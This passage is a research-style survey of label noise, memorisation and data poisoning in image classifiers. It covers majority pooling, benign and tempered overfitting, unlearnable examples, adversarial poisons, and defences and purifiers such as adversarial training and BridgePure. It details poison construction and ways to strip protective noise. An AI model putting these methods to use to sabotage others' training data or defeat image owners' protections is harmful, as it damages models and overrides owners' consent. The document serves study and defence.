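Before this experiment, a common explanation of why networks do well on new inputs was that something in their design or training stops them from fitting arbitrary labels, so a good fit has to reflect a real pattern. The experiment undermined that explanation, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the result as an obstacle for classical learning theory.

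In the same experiments, when Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, but their test error rose steadily with the randomised share. This result is less famous but matters more for poisoning. Wrong labels did reduce accuracy, and later work has mostly studied how much they lower it and when.

### Outvoting the wrong labels

A year later, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported an apparently opposite result in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled pictures and added α randomly labelled pictures for each correctly labelled one. The table shows how well the best network did at the highest α they tried.

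| Dataset | Random labels per certainly correct label (α) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 70% (correct label among the network's top five) |

If every randomly labelled picture counts as a poison, the first row has a poisoning budget of ε = 10,000%, or 100 random labels for each clean one. But the random labels cover all ten classes, so about a tenth of them are correct by chance. In every 101 labels on pictures of a 7, "7" appears about 11 times and each other digit about 10 times, so the correct label is still the most common.

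A lead of 11 to 10 is useless for a single picture, because chance easily reverses it. But it becomes reliable when the network pools many similar pictures. Suppose m similar pictures have correct labels and αm more have random labels from K classes. The correct label's lead over any one wrong label is then m on average, with a standard deviation of √(2αm/K), and the ratio of the two is

$$\sqrt{\frac{mK}{2\alpha}}$$

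When each correctly labelled MNIST picture comes with 100 randomly labelled copies (α = 100), the correct label's expected lead over any other label is 0.22 standard deviations for one picture, and it is the most common label only about one time in six. For 1,000 similar pictures the lead is 7.1 standard deviations, and the correct label is practically always the most common.

The formula also predicts that the number of correct labels a network needs should grow in proportion to α. Rolnick and colleagues found roughly this on MNIST, where reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50. Over the whole range, the number needed grew slightly faster than α.

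They suggest that the pooling happens in the gradients. Within a batch, the gradients from randomly labelled pictures roughly cancel, while those from correctly labelled pictures add up. Larger batches did make their networks more robust. When they simulated an infinitely large batch with a modified loss function, accuracy didn't fall at all as α rose.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Rolnick and colleagues trained their networks on labels that no network could fit completely. The randomly labelled pictures were copies of the correctly labelled ones, so each picture appeared with many conflicting labels. Rolnick and colleagues also kept all the correct labels, and they found that losing correct labels does more harm than adding wrong ones. They say that their results don't cover an adversary.

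Priebe, Huang and colleagues later proved a version of the majority argument in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022). With K classes, if each label is wrong with probability p and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes, the correct label stays the most common as long as p < (K − 1)/K, or 90% for ten classes. They showed that below this threshold, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy given unlimited data. The proof requires the network's estimated label probabilities to converge to the true ones, so it doesn't cover a network that reproduces each wrong label it has seen.

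### One neighbour or many

The nearest-neighbour rule mentioned earlier helps connect the two experiments. It gives a new picture the most common label among its k most similar training pictures. With k = 1, it fits every training label, including the wrong ones, because each training picture is its own nearest neighbour.

Suppose a share p of the labels is wrong at random, there are two classes, and all the neighbours really belong to the new picture's class. A single neighbour then errs on a share p of new pictures. With a larger odd k, the rule errs only if more than half of the k labels are wrong:

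$$\sum_{j>k/2}\binom{k}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{k-j}$$

| Share of wrong labels (p) | Errors, 1 neighbour | Errors, 3 neighbours | Errors, 11 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0.26% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% |

With 101 neighbours, even 40% wrong labels cause only about 2% errors.

A network can behave either way, depending on how long it trains. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a plain network with two hidden layers on MNIST for 200 passes through the data. They gave some of the training images random wrong labels and measured accuracy on clean test images after every pass.

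| Wrong labels (λ) | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy after 200 passes | One nearest neighbour, in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 80% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 60% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 40% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 20% |

Accuracy peaked after an average of three to six passes through the training data, when the network behaved like a nearest-neighbour classifier that takes a vote among many neighbours. By the end of training, it had fitted 96% to 98% of the wrong labels and was only slightly more accurate than a classifier that uses a single neighbour. The peak accuracies are slightly too high because the best pass was chosen using the test set.

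The results in the last two columns also explain much of why small poisoning budgets do little damage. Random wrong labels on 3% of the training set lower accuracy by about 3 percentage points if the network copies them as faithfully as a single nearest neighbour does, and by almost nothing if the correct labels of similar pictures outweigh them. In both cases, a wrong label has little effect beyond the pictures most like its own.

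### Common patterns first, exceptions later

Early in training, networks tend to follow the majority label among similar examples because they learn shared patterns before exceptions. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for a single pass through the data from 100 different random starts and checked 1,000 examples each time. With real pictures, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time, which suggests that it had learned patterns that some pictures fit better than others. When they replaced the pictures with random noise, all the examples were about equally hard.

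Differences in the gradients may explain why the network learns the correct labels before it fits the wrong ones. Early in training, thousands of correctly labelled 7s push the weights in similar directions, while the mislabelled 7s push them towards nine different labels. Once the network recognises 7s with confidence, the correctly labelled ones produce almost no gradient. The mislabelled ones now have large losses, so their gradients dominate the later steps and the network starts fitting them one by one.

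The timing in the MNIST experiment fits this account. After five passes through training data with 20% of the labels wrong, the network still gave the true label to 96.3% of the mislabelled images. It began fitting wrong labels in large numbers after 10 to 12 passes and had fitted half of them after roughly 20.

Stopping training early can avoid most of the damage from random wrong labels, but the trainer has to know when to stop. However, *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that in some networks, test error rises as they fit wrong labels and then falls again with longer training. In tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this effect was strong in wide networks with 10% wrong labels and absent below 2.5%. According to *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), the harm from training too long depends on the network's capacity and on how the trainer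 optimises it.

### Benign and tempered overfitting

Fitting the errors in the training data is a form of overfitting. Researchers call it benign if it doesn't raise test error and tempered if the increase is limited. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) defines these terms using R, the test error that a method approaches as the training set grows without limit. Let R* be the lowest error any classifier could have, and K the number of equally common classes.

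| Type | Test error in the limit |
|---|---|
| Benign | R = R* |
| Tempered | R* < R < 1 − 1/K |
| Catastrophic | R = 1 − 1/K, the same as guessing |

A nearest-neighbour classifier's overfitting is tempered when it uses a fixed number of neighbours, whether one or several. If the number of neighbours grows slowly with the training set, the overfitting is benign, though the classifier no longer fits every label.

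Mallinar and colleagues trained large residual networks to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, flipping varying shares of the training labels and continuing until the networks fitted every label. As the training set grew, the extra error levelled off above zero. In several of their experiments it roughly equalled the share of flipped labels, as it does for a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training example. When training was stopped early, more data brought the extra error close to zero.

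Truly benign overfitting needs a lot of room. A simplified linear example shows how much. Suppose each input has d independent random components with a variance of 1, and the classifier has to shift the score of one training input z_i by an amount c to fit its wrong label. It can do this by adding (c/d)z_i to its weights, because z_i · z_i is about d. For an unrelated test input z, the product z_i · z is only about √d in size, so its score moves by about c/√d. With m wrong labels, these small random shifts add up to about

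$$c\sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}$$

This is negligible if d is much larger than m. With 100 wrong labels and a million components, it is 0.01c. But with 1,500 wrong labels and the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, it would be 0.7c, which is large enough to be harmful.

The proofs have similar requirements. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) proves that overfitting is benign for a linear classifier with a constant term if, among other conditions, the two classes are far enough apart and the total variance of the inputs is well above n^(3/2), where n is the number of training examples. With a variance of 1 in every direction, 50,000 examples would need more than 11 million dimensions. No ordinary image dataset comes near that, though the condition may not be necessary. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all the benign results for neural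 networks also need many more dimensions than examples. It studies data of fixed dimension and finds that fitting the noise does harm.

Tempered overfitting is easier to prove under realistic conditions. Mallinar and colleagues analysed kernel regression, which learns broad patterns readily and finer ones with more difficulty. The kernel's eigenvalues measure how readily it learns each pattern. If the i-th eigenvalue shrinks like i^(−a) with a > 1, and the random errors in the training values have variance σ², then the mean squared error on new data, counting their noise too, approaches

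$$a\,\sigma^2$$

when the method fits the training data exactly. The best possible value is σ², so overfitting costs (a − 1)σ². For the kernel that corresponds to a very wide ReLU network, a is (d + 1)/d, where d is the dimension of the data, and the cost is σ²/d. If the eigenvalues shrink much faster, as they do for the popular Gaussian kernel, the overfitting is catastrophic. The derivation relies on approximations from physics, though simulations matched it closely.

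For deep networks, *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves that overfitting is tempered for the smallest network that fits every label, and typically also for a larger one picked at random from those that fit. The proof doesn't require an unusually high or low input dimension. The paper shows that a network needs roughly H(p)·N weights, each with one of two values, to fit N labels when a share p of them is wrong. H is the binary entropy, the number of bits per example needed to record which labels are wrong. For 50,000 examples with 3% wrong labels, that is only about 9,700 weights. Gradient descent produces neither the smallest network nor a random one, so the result supports the pattern seen in real networks but doesn't fully explain it.

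These results assume random errors. *Deep lifts* (2026) instead allows an adversary to look at the training inputs, choose a share ε of them and shift their labels by a limited amount. It studies randomly drawn networks on regression, which predicts numbers instead of classes. The upper bound on their error grows in proportion to ε, so the overfitting is again tempered. But this adversary changes only labels, while the strongest attacks on deep networks also design the inputs.

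### What memorising is good for

The most accurate networks fit wrong labels, even if doing so never helps them. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains this by the many rare cases in real data. A class such as "bird" consists of many subgroups, including different species, angles and backgrounds, and some appear only once in a training set of n pictures. A network may be unable to work out the label of such a picture from the others, so it has to memorise it. If the subgroup makes up about 1/n of all pictures, memorising the one example lets the network classify roughly another 1/n of new pictures correctly.

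A mislabelled picture can look just like an unusual picture with a correct label. If the training set contains nothing similar, there is no way to tell which it is, and since most labels are correct, the best policy is to fit the given label. Many similar pictures would reveal the correct label, so memorising a wrong one would be unnecessary and could do harm.

Feldman proved that each example a learner fails to fit adds to its expected error. In a dataset of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subgroups, where the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. A learner that fails to fit these examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Even the best learner has an error rate of about 15% in this setting.

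Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this on real networks. They measured how much a training example i is memorised by comparing networks trained with and without it:

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr\big[f(x_i)=y_i\mid i\text{ in training set}\big]-\Pr\big[f(x_i)=y_i\mid i\text{ left out}\big]$$

The influence of example i on a test picture is the same difference between networks trained with and without i, measured on that picture. Estimating either quantity one example at a time would take millions of training runs, so the researchers trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained with i to those trained without it.

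On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. For 1,462 test pictures, or 2.92% of the test set, training on a memorised example of the same class raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. Of these, 1,298 depended that strongly on only one training example. The most strongly linked pairs of training and test pictures were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but most of the other pairs just looked alike.

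The clearest evidence that this influence is local comes from CIFAR-100. When Feldman and Zhang removed the influential training examples and retrained, overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test pictures that these examples had strongly influenced, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Those pictures account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so removing the examples made almost no difference to accuracy on the other 9,112.

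### Strong on average, weak at single points

Feldman and Zhang measured the influence of examples already in the dataset and did not plant wrong labels. But a network has no way to distinguish a rare example from a poisoned one, so the mechanism should work the same way for both. If one correctly labelled picture of an unusual bird can make the network recognise a similar bird, one mislabelled picture in its place can make the network get that bird wrong. Predictions on the rest of the test set would hardly change in either case.

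In the linear example, fitting a wrong label moves the score of an unrelated input by about c/√d, but moves the score of an input nearly identical to the poison by almost the full c. The smaller the effect on other inputs, the more freely the classifier can label one point differently from the rest. An attacker who adds the target itself with a wrong label uses this directly, and the clean-label attacks described earlier imitate the effect with less suspicious images. This also fits the finding that images which clean networks learn late or unreliably are usually easier to attack, if those images have few neighbours to counteract a poison.

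More evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause an error. A memorised wrong label creates a small region around its picture where the network gives the wrong answer. Ordinary test pictures rarely fall into such a region, but an attacker can search for a small change that moves a picture into one. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), the error rate on adversarial examples jumped as the share of wrong training labels rose, while the ordinary test error grew much more slowly. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that, with enough training data, any classifier that fits random wrong labels is vulnerable to adversarial examples.

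The network's ability to fit an exception locally largely explains both its robustness on average and its weakness at chosen points. This explanation is incomplete for backdoor attacks, which rely on a shared pattern rather than one memorised picture. Even then, the network can learn the wrong response to the pattern with little effect on clean inputs, because they don't contain it.

### When there is too little data, or the errors agree

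Pooling should fail when there are too few correct labels. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the CIFAR datasets and a vision transformer from scratch on ImageNet and two of its subsets. They mixed in random wrong labels and lengthened training so that the networks were trained on the correct labels as often as before.

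| Dataset | No wrong labels | ε = 10% | ε = 50% | ε = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.30% | 95.11% | 89.19% | 85.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.96% | 77.33% | 63.71% | 61.65% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 62.30% | 62.50% | 54.56% | 50.79% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 64.52% | 63.36% | 57.22% | 45.92% |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 73.78% | 73.53% | 73.68% | 74.78% |

The network trained on the full ImageNet lost no accuracy even with one wrong label for every right one. It gained slightly, which Peng and Jin attribute to the extra training. The total amount of data is the most likely reason it did better than the networks trained on the 10-class and 100-class subsets. If the subsets kept all their pictures, each class had about 1,300 in all three tests, so the number of pictures per class doesn't explain the difference. Spreading the wrong labels over more classes doesn't explain it either,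 because the 100-class subset lost more accuracy than the 10-class one. Peng and Jin introduced the errors dynamically, which probably means that a picture got a new random label each time it came up. The network could then never memorise a particular wrong label, which may be why accuracy held up so much better on CIFAR-10 here than on MNIST after 200 passes with fixed wrong labels.

Random label errors cancel out only because they are spread across different classes. Rolnick and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 20 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. They gradually shifted the wrong labels towards one wrong class for each digit. Accuracy stayed about the same until that label was nearly as common as the correct one, and then it fell. Peng and Jin also found that classifiers were more fragile when the label errors were systematic. If all the wrong labels for a class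 were the same, one wrong label for every correct one would be enough to produce a tie.

An attacker can coordinate the gradients of the poisoned examples as well as their labels. In Gradient Canceling, every poisoned example helps push the weights towards the same bad solution, so averaging over a batch adds up their effects instead of removing them. Robustness to random wrong labels is therefore poor evidence of robustness to deliberate poisoning.

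Errors in real datasets fall somewhere in between. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced a version of CIFAR-10 labeled by paid online workers. About 17% to 18% of the labels in one set are wrong, and *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) found that the wrong label is often the most similar class, such as "horse" for a deer.

Errors with such structure can be more harmful than random ones, but not always. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, to label medical images. It then compared networks trained on those labels with networks trained on labels that had random errors at the same rate, using AUC, the chance that a network ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. On microscope images of tissue, with 27.2% of the labels wrong, the networks trained on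 BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.09 to 0.11 lower. On skin lesions, where BiomedCLIP failed to separate the finer categories, they scored up to 0.195 lower, but on chest X-rays they scored 0.027 to 0.044 higher.

In an extreme case, Baygorrea and Gomes gave every MNIST training image a wrong label, with the labels spread evenly over the nine incorrect digits. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network learned the one pattern that all the wrong labels shared, which was that no image was ever labelled with its true digit (no 7 was labelled "7", for example).

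## When every training image can be altered

Slightly altering every training image can also make accuracy collapse, even when every label is correct. The poisons' share λ is then 100%, and the budget ε has no finite value because no clean examples remain. The limits on small budgets don't apply, since they depend on clean data outweighing the poisons.

In most papers on this setting, the person altering the pictures owns them. Huang and colleagues, whose faint noise made a network fail on birds, were thinking of people who post photographs, and called the altered pictures unlearnable examples. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, considered a social media company that has to show its users' pictures publicly but doesn't want competitors to train on them.

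Their method adapts gradient matching. They argue that running many targeted attacks at once wouldn't work, because a single target can require up to 10% of the training data. Instead, they aligned the training gradient of the altered images with the gradient of a loss that rewards wrong answers on all the clean images. Changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 65.70% to 37.58%.

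### Noise that is easier to learn than the picture

The noise that Huang and colleagues added to pictures of birds can be added to pictures of every class at once. They call it error-minimising noise because the algorithm adjusts it to lower a surrogate network's loss on the altered pictures.

When this noise was added to every CIFAR-10 training image, a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from about 94% to about 20% in two later comparisons and 25% in a third. Random noise of the same size lowers accuracy only to 90.5%, so the damage comes from how this noise is designed.

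### Features of another class

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, found a simpler construction that does more damage. The poisoner trains one network on clean data and keeps its weights θ* fixed. Each training picture x then gets a small change δ that makes this network misclassify it, exactly as in an ordinary adversarial example, but keeps its correct label y. There are two versions:

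$$\max_{\delta}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta,\theta^{*}),\,y\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min_{\delta}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta,\theta^{*}),\,g(y)\big)$$

The first attack pushes each picture towards any wrong class. The second pushes every picture of a class towards the same wrong class g(y), for example all dogs towards "cat". Both take 250 small steps per picture, and both avoid the attacker's two-level problem because the network's weights stay fixed while the pictures are altered.

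On CIFAR-10, the first version cut a new ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. The poisons also worked on four other network designs, which scored between 6% and 11%. The next table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on altered ImageNet pictures. Trained on clean pictures, it scored 66.56%.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Any wrong class | One set wrong class for each class |
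|---|---|---|
| 4 out of 255 | 45.07% | 3.57% |
| 8 out of 255 | 36.63% | 1.45% |

A change of 4 out of 255 in a pixel's value is almost invisible. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the first version does less damage on ImageNet because it pushes pictures towards relatively few of the 1,000 classes, which makes the added features poor predictors of the label, so the network doesn't use them.

A network trained on these altered pictures does learn from them, but it learns the wrong associations. In one experiment, it labelled 99.99% of the altered training pictures correctly, but only 6.16% of the same pictures without the changes. When the changes pushed dogs towards "cat", the network learned to associate faint cat features with the label "dog", so it labelled unaltered cats as dogs. Relabelling the altered pictures with the poisoner's network before training raised accuracy from 6.25% to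 75.69%, but victims don't normally have access to that network.

This resembles training on systematically wrong labels. A person sees a correctly labelled dog, but in every picture the label is wrong for the features the poisoner added.

### The shortcut explanation

Error-minimising noise is designed to lower a network's loss, and adversarial poisons are designed to raise it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for what they have in common. They subtracted the clean pictures from the altered ones and trained a linear classifier to predict each picture's label from the difference alone. It fitted at least 91.5% of the labels for every attack they tested, and 100% for most. A linear classifier trained on the clean pictures fitted only 49.9%.

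The changes are therefore almost linearly separable by label. This makes them a shortcut, a feature that easily predicts the training labels but is useless on test pictures. As with the birds, a network that fits the labels this way learns little about the real content of the pictures.

It may seem odd that a network would notice such faint changes at all. Suppose a pattern raises or lowers each of d pixel values by c, and a linear detector adds up the pixel values with matching signs. The pattern contributes cd to the total. If the picture's own pixel values varied independently with standard deviation s, their contribution would vary by only about s√d, so the pattern would stand out by

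$$\frac{cd}{s\sqrt d}=\frac{c\sqrt d}{s}$$

standard deviations. With c = 8, s = 60 and the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 picture, this is about 7.4. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are correlated, so the true figure depends on the pattern, but it shows how a change too faint to see can be easy to detect.

To test whether a shortcut is enough, Yu and colleagues made noise without a network or any pictures. They gave each class a different corner of a high-dimensional cube and drew a random point near that corner for each picture. They turned every coordinate into an 8-by-8-pixel patch and scaled the result down until it was faint. Adding this noise to the training pictures lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.69% to 13.54%. Making the noise for 100 classes of ImageNet took under three seconds, compared with more than seven hours for either of the other methods. Without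 the patches, random crops and flips kept accuracy high.

Linear separability is sufficient but not necessary for the noise to work. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample, "autoregressive" noise, in which a fixed rule generates each pixel's change from those of its neighbours. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of the labels from this noise, yet a ResNet-18 trained on pictures with it still scored only 13.77%. A small convolutional network can separate the noise by class, so a pattern that is simple in a broader sense may be enough. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) proposes another explanation, based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

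Networks also learn more from the real content than their test scores suggest. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on altered pictures, kept their features, and retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean pictures. With adversarial poisons, accuracy rose to as much as 69.99%, compared with 35.97% for the features of an untrained network. With error-minimising noise, it reached only 39.56%. This is consistent with how the methods differ, because adversarial poisons contain real features with misleading labels, and a new last layer can match those features to the correct labels. Training a new network on the 5,000 clean pictures alone still gives higher accuracy, about 82%.

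### How much clean data restores accuracy

Yu and colleagues altered different shares of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on each mixture. They also trained networks on only the clean images from each mixture, and comparing the two shows how much the altered images help or hurt.

| Share left clean | Budget ε | Clean part alone | With error-minimising noise | With adversarial poisons | With synthetic noise |
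|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no finite value | no data | 19.9% | 6.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 900% | 82.6% | 85.2% | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| 20% | 400% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 88.2% | 86.3% |
| 50% | 100% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 25% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 93.7% | 94.0% |

Leaving 10% of the training pictures clean raises accuracy from 20% or less to about 85%. At that share and above, accuracy stays close to what training on the clean pictures alone would give. The altered pictures add about three points when 10% of the data is clean and almost nothing when half is.

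Fowl and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet. When 10% of the pictures were clean, training on those alone gave 45.18% accuracy, and adding the altered pictures raised it to 47.81%. When half were clean, adding the altered pictures lowered accuracy from 62.79% to 61.20%.

The gradients suggest why the clean pictures still teach the network so much. If a share q of the pictures is clean, the training gradient is

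$$q\,g_{\text{clean}}+(1-q)\,g_{\text{altered}}$$

Once the network has learned the shortcut, it fits the altered pictures and g_altered is close to zero. The shortcut doesn't help with clean pictures, so their loss stays high and the remaining gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by q. Adversarial poisons mislead the network, but a poisoned picture labelled "dog" still shows a dog. The visible content therefore predicts the label in all the pictures, while the clean ones contradict the link between the false features and the label.

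Faint noise of this kind mostly removes an image's value as training data but does little to undo what the model learns from other images. Altering half of CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy by about two points, roughly the same as deleting that half. Gradient Canceling, which designs poisoned images to counteract the clean data, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 18 points at the same budget of ε = 100% (equal numbers of poisoned and clean images), but its attacker knew the clean data and the network.

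This makes the method impractical for someone who wants to ruin a model, unless they control almost the whole dataset or at least a whole class. It is more useful to an image owner who only wants to keep a trainer from benefiting from certain pictures.

### Compression, adversarial training and purification

A trainer whose pictures have all been altered can still try to remove or suppress the noise. The methods that take the least computation are converting the pictures to greyscale, which removes colour differences, and compressing them as JPEG files, which discards fine detail. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested these methods against 12 kinds of noise and reported that they restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to an average of 81.73%.

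Adversarial training is more expensive. At every step it looks for the most harmful small change to each training picture, then trains the network on the changed version:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\operatorname*{avg}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\rho}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta,\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The network has to give the right label under any change to the pixel values within the limit ρ. It therefore can't rely on a shortcut that such a change could erase, and has to use the visible content instead.

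Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared this with their own method, orthogonal projection. It first trains a linear classifier on the altered pictures, and this classifier tends to learn the noise. It then removes the directions the classifier uses from every picture. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures. Adversarial training used ρ = 8/255.

| Training pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
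|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| Error-minimising, different for each picture | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | 14.49% | 85.56% | 89.98% |
| Adversarial poisons | 7.96% | 85.32% | 14.74% |
| Synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues | 25.75% | 86.18% | 87.99% |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 15.35% | 11.77% | 87.94% |
| One-Pixel Shortcut with error-minimising noise | 20.11% | 12.22% | 39.43% |

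Adversarial training comes within two points of its result on clean data against every noise type in the table that keeps to small changes. It falls about three points short against autoregressive noise. It fails against One-Pixel Shortcut, which changes the same pixel in every picture of a class by more than the limit ρ. Projection handles this attack easily because a linear classifier can find the pixel.

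Adversarial training lowers accuracy more on harder tasks. It lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by 7 points, but according to Fowl and colleagues it cuts a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet from 76.13% to 47.91%. Someone training on altered ImageNet pictures would therefore recover much less of the original accuracy with this method than on CIFAR-10.

Purification is an attempt to reconstruct the clean pictures. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) relies on public access to the tool used to protect the pictures. The trainer collects a few unprotected pictures of the same kind and runs them through the tool to get pairs of clean and altered versions. The trainer then uses these pairs to train a generative model that turns altered pictures back into clean ones, and runs the dataset through it.

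With 500 pairs, this restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to over 93% for seven of nine kinds of noise, compared with 94.01% for clean data. Adversarial poisons were harder to remove. Accuracy reached 86.81% with 500 pairs and 92.91% with 4,000. On photographs of 100 people, 500 pairs raised accuracy against error-minimising noise from 1.72% to 87.80%, about the same as without noise. These are the best results from several settings, so a trainer who can't compare settings on clean test pictures might do slightly worse. An older purifier in the same comparison, which needs no clean pictures, restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to between 83% and 90%.

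### How durable the protection is

The protection also proved fragile in 2026 tests, though some kinds of noise withstood adversarial training better than others. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) applied adversarial training to eight kinds of noise on CIFAR-10, using a VGG19 network and a perturbation limit of 4/255. With five of them, accuracy reached 80% to 86%, close to the 85% they expected from clean data. Error-minimising noise limited accuracy to 72.41%, a version designed to resist adversarial training limited it to 51.09%, and One-Pixel Shortcut to 12.20%.

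The small limit probably explains the resistant version's result. With a limit of 8 out of 255, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached 87.07% against the same kind of noise, and Wang and colleagues reached 85.47%, though both used a different network.

Shortcuts can also make altered datasets easy to recognise. Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained a linear classifier on whole pictures, since a real trainer can't subtract the clean versions to isolate the noise. The classifier fitted 99.98% of the labels when the pictures contained error-minimising noise, and 48.04% when they were clean. The test did not detect autoregressive noise, because the classifier fitted only 48.75% of those labels, about the same as for clean pictures.

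Many trainers start with a network that has already learned useful features from other pictures. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) found that error-minimising noise limited a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to 18.47% accuracy, but that every poisoning method tested was much weaker when the network started with pretrained weights and some of its layers were kept fixed. Fixing the early layers weakened the protection more than fixing the late ones, perhaps because fixed early layers can't learn to detect the noise.

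Pretraining alone may not be enough. In Hapuarachchi and Xiong's experiments, a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 76.56% accuracy on adversarial poisons but only 30.76% on error-minimising noise.

Researchers are still developing stronger noise. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports that existing methods hold up poorly against five defences, and presents a new method that held up better than 12 earlier ones, including in tests with defences designed specifically against it. But owners can't add better noise to copies that someone has already downloaded. As Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out, published pictures have to withstand future countermeasures as well as current ones.
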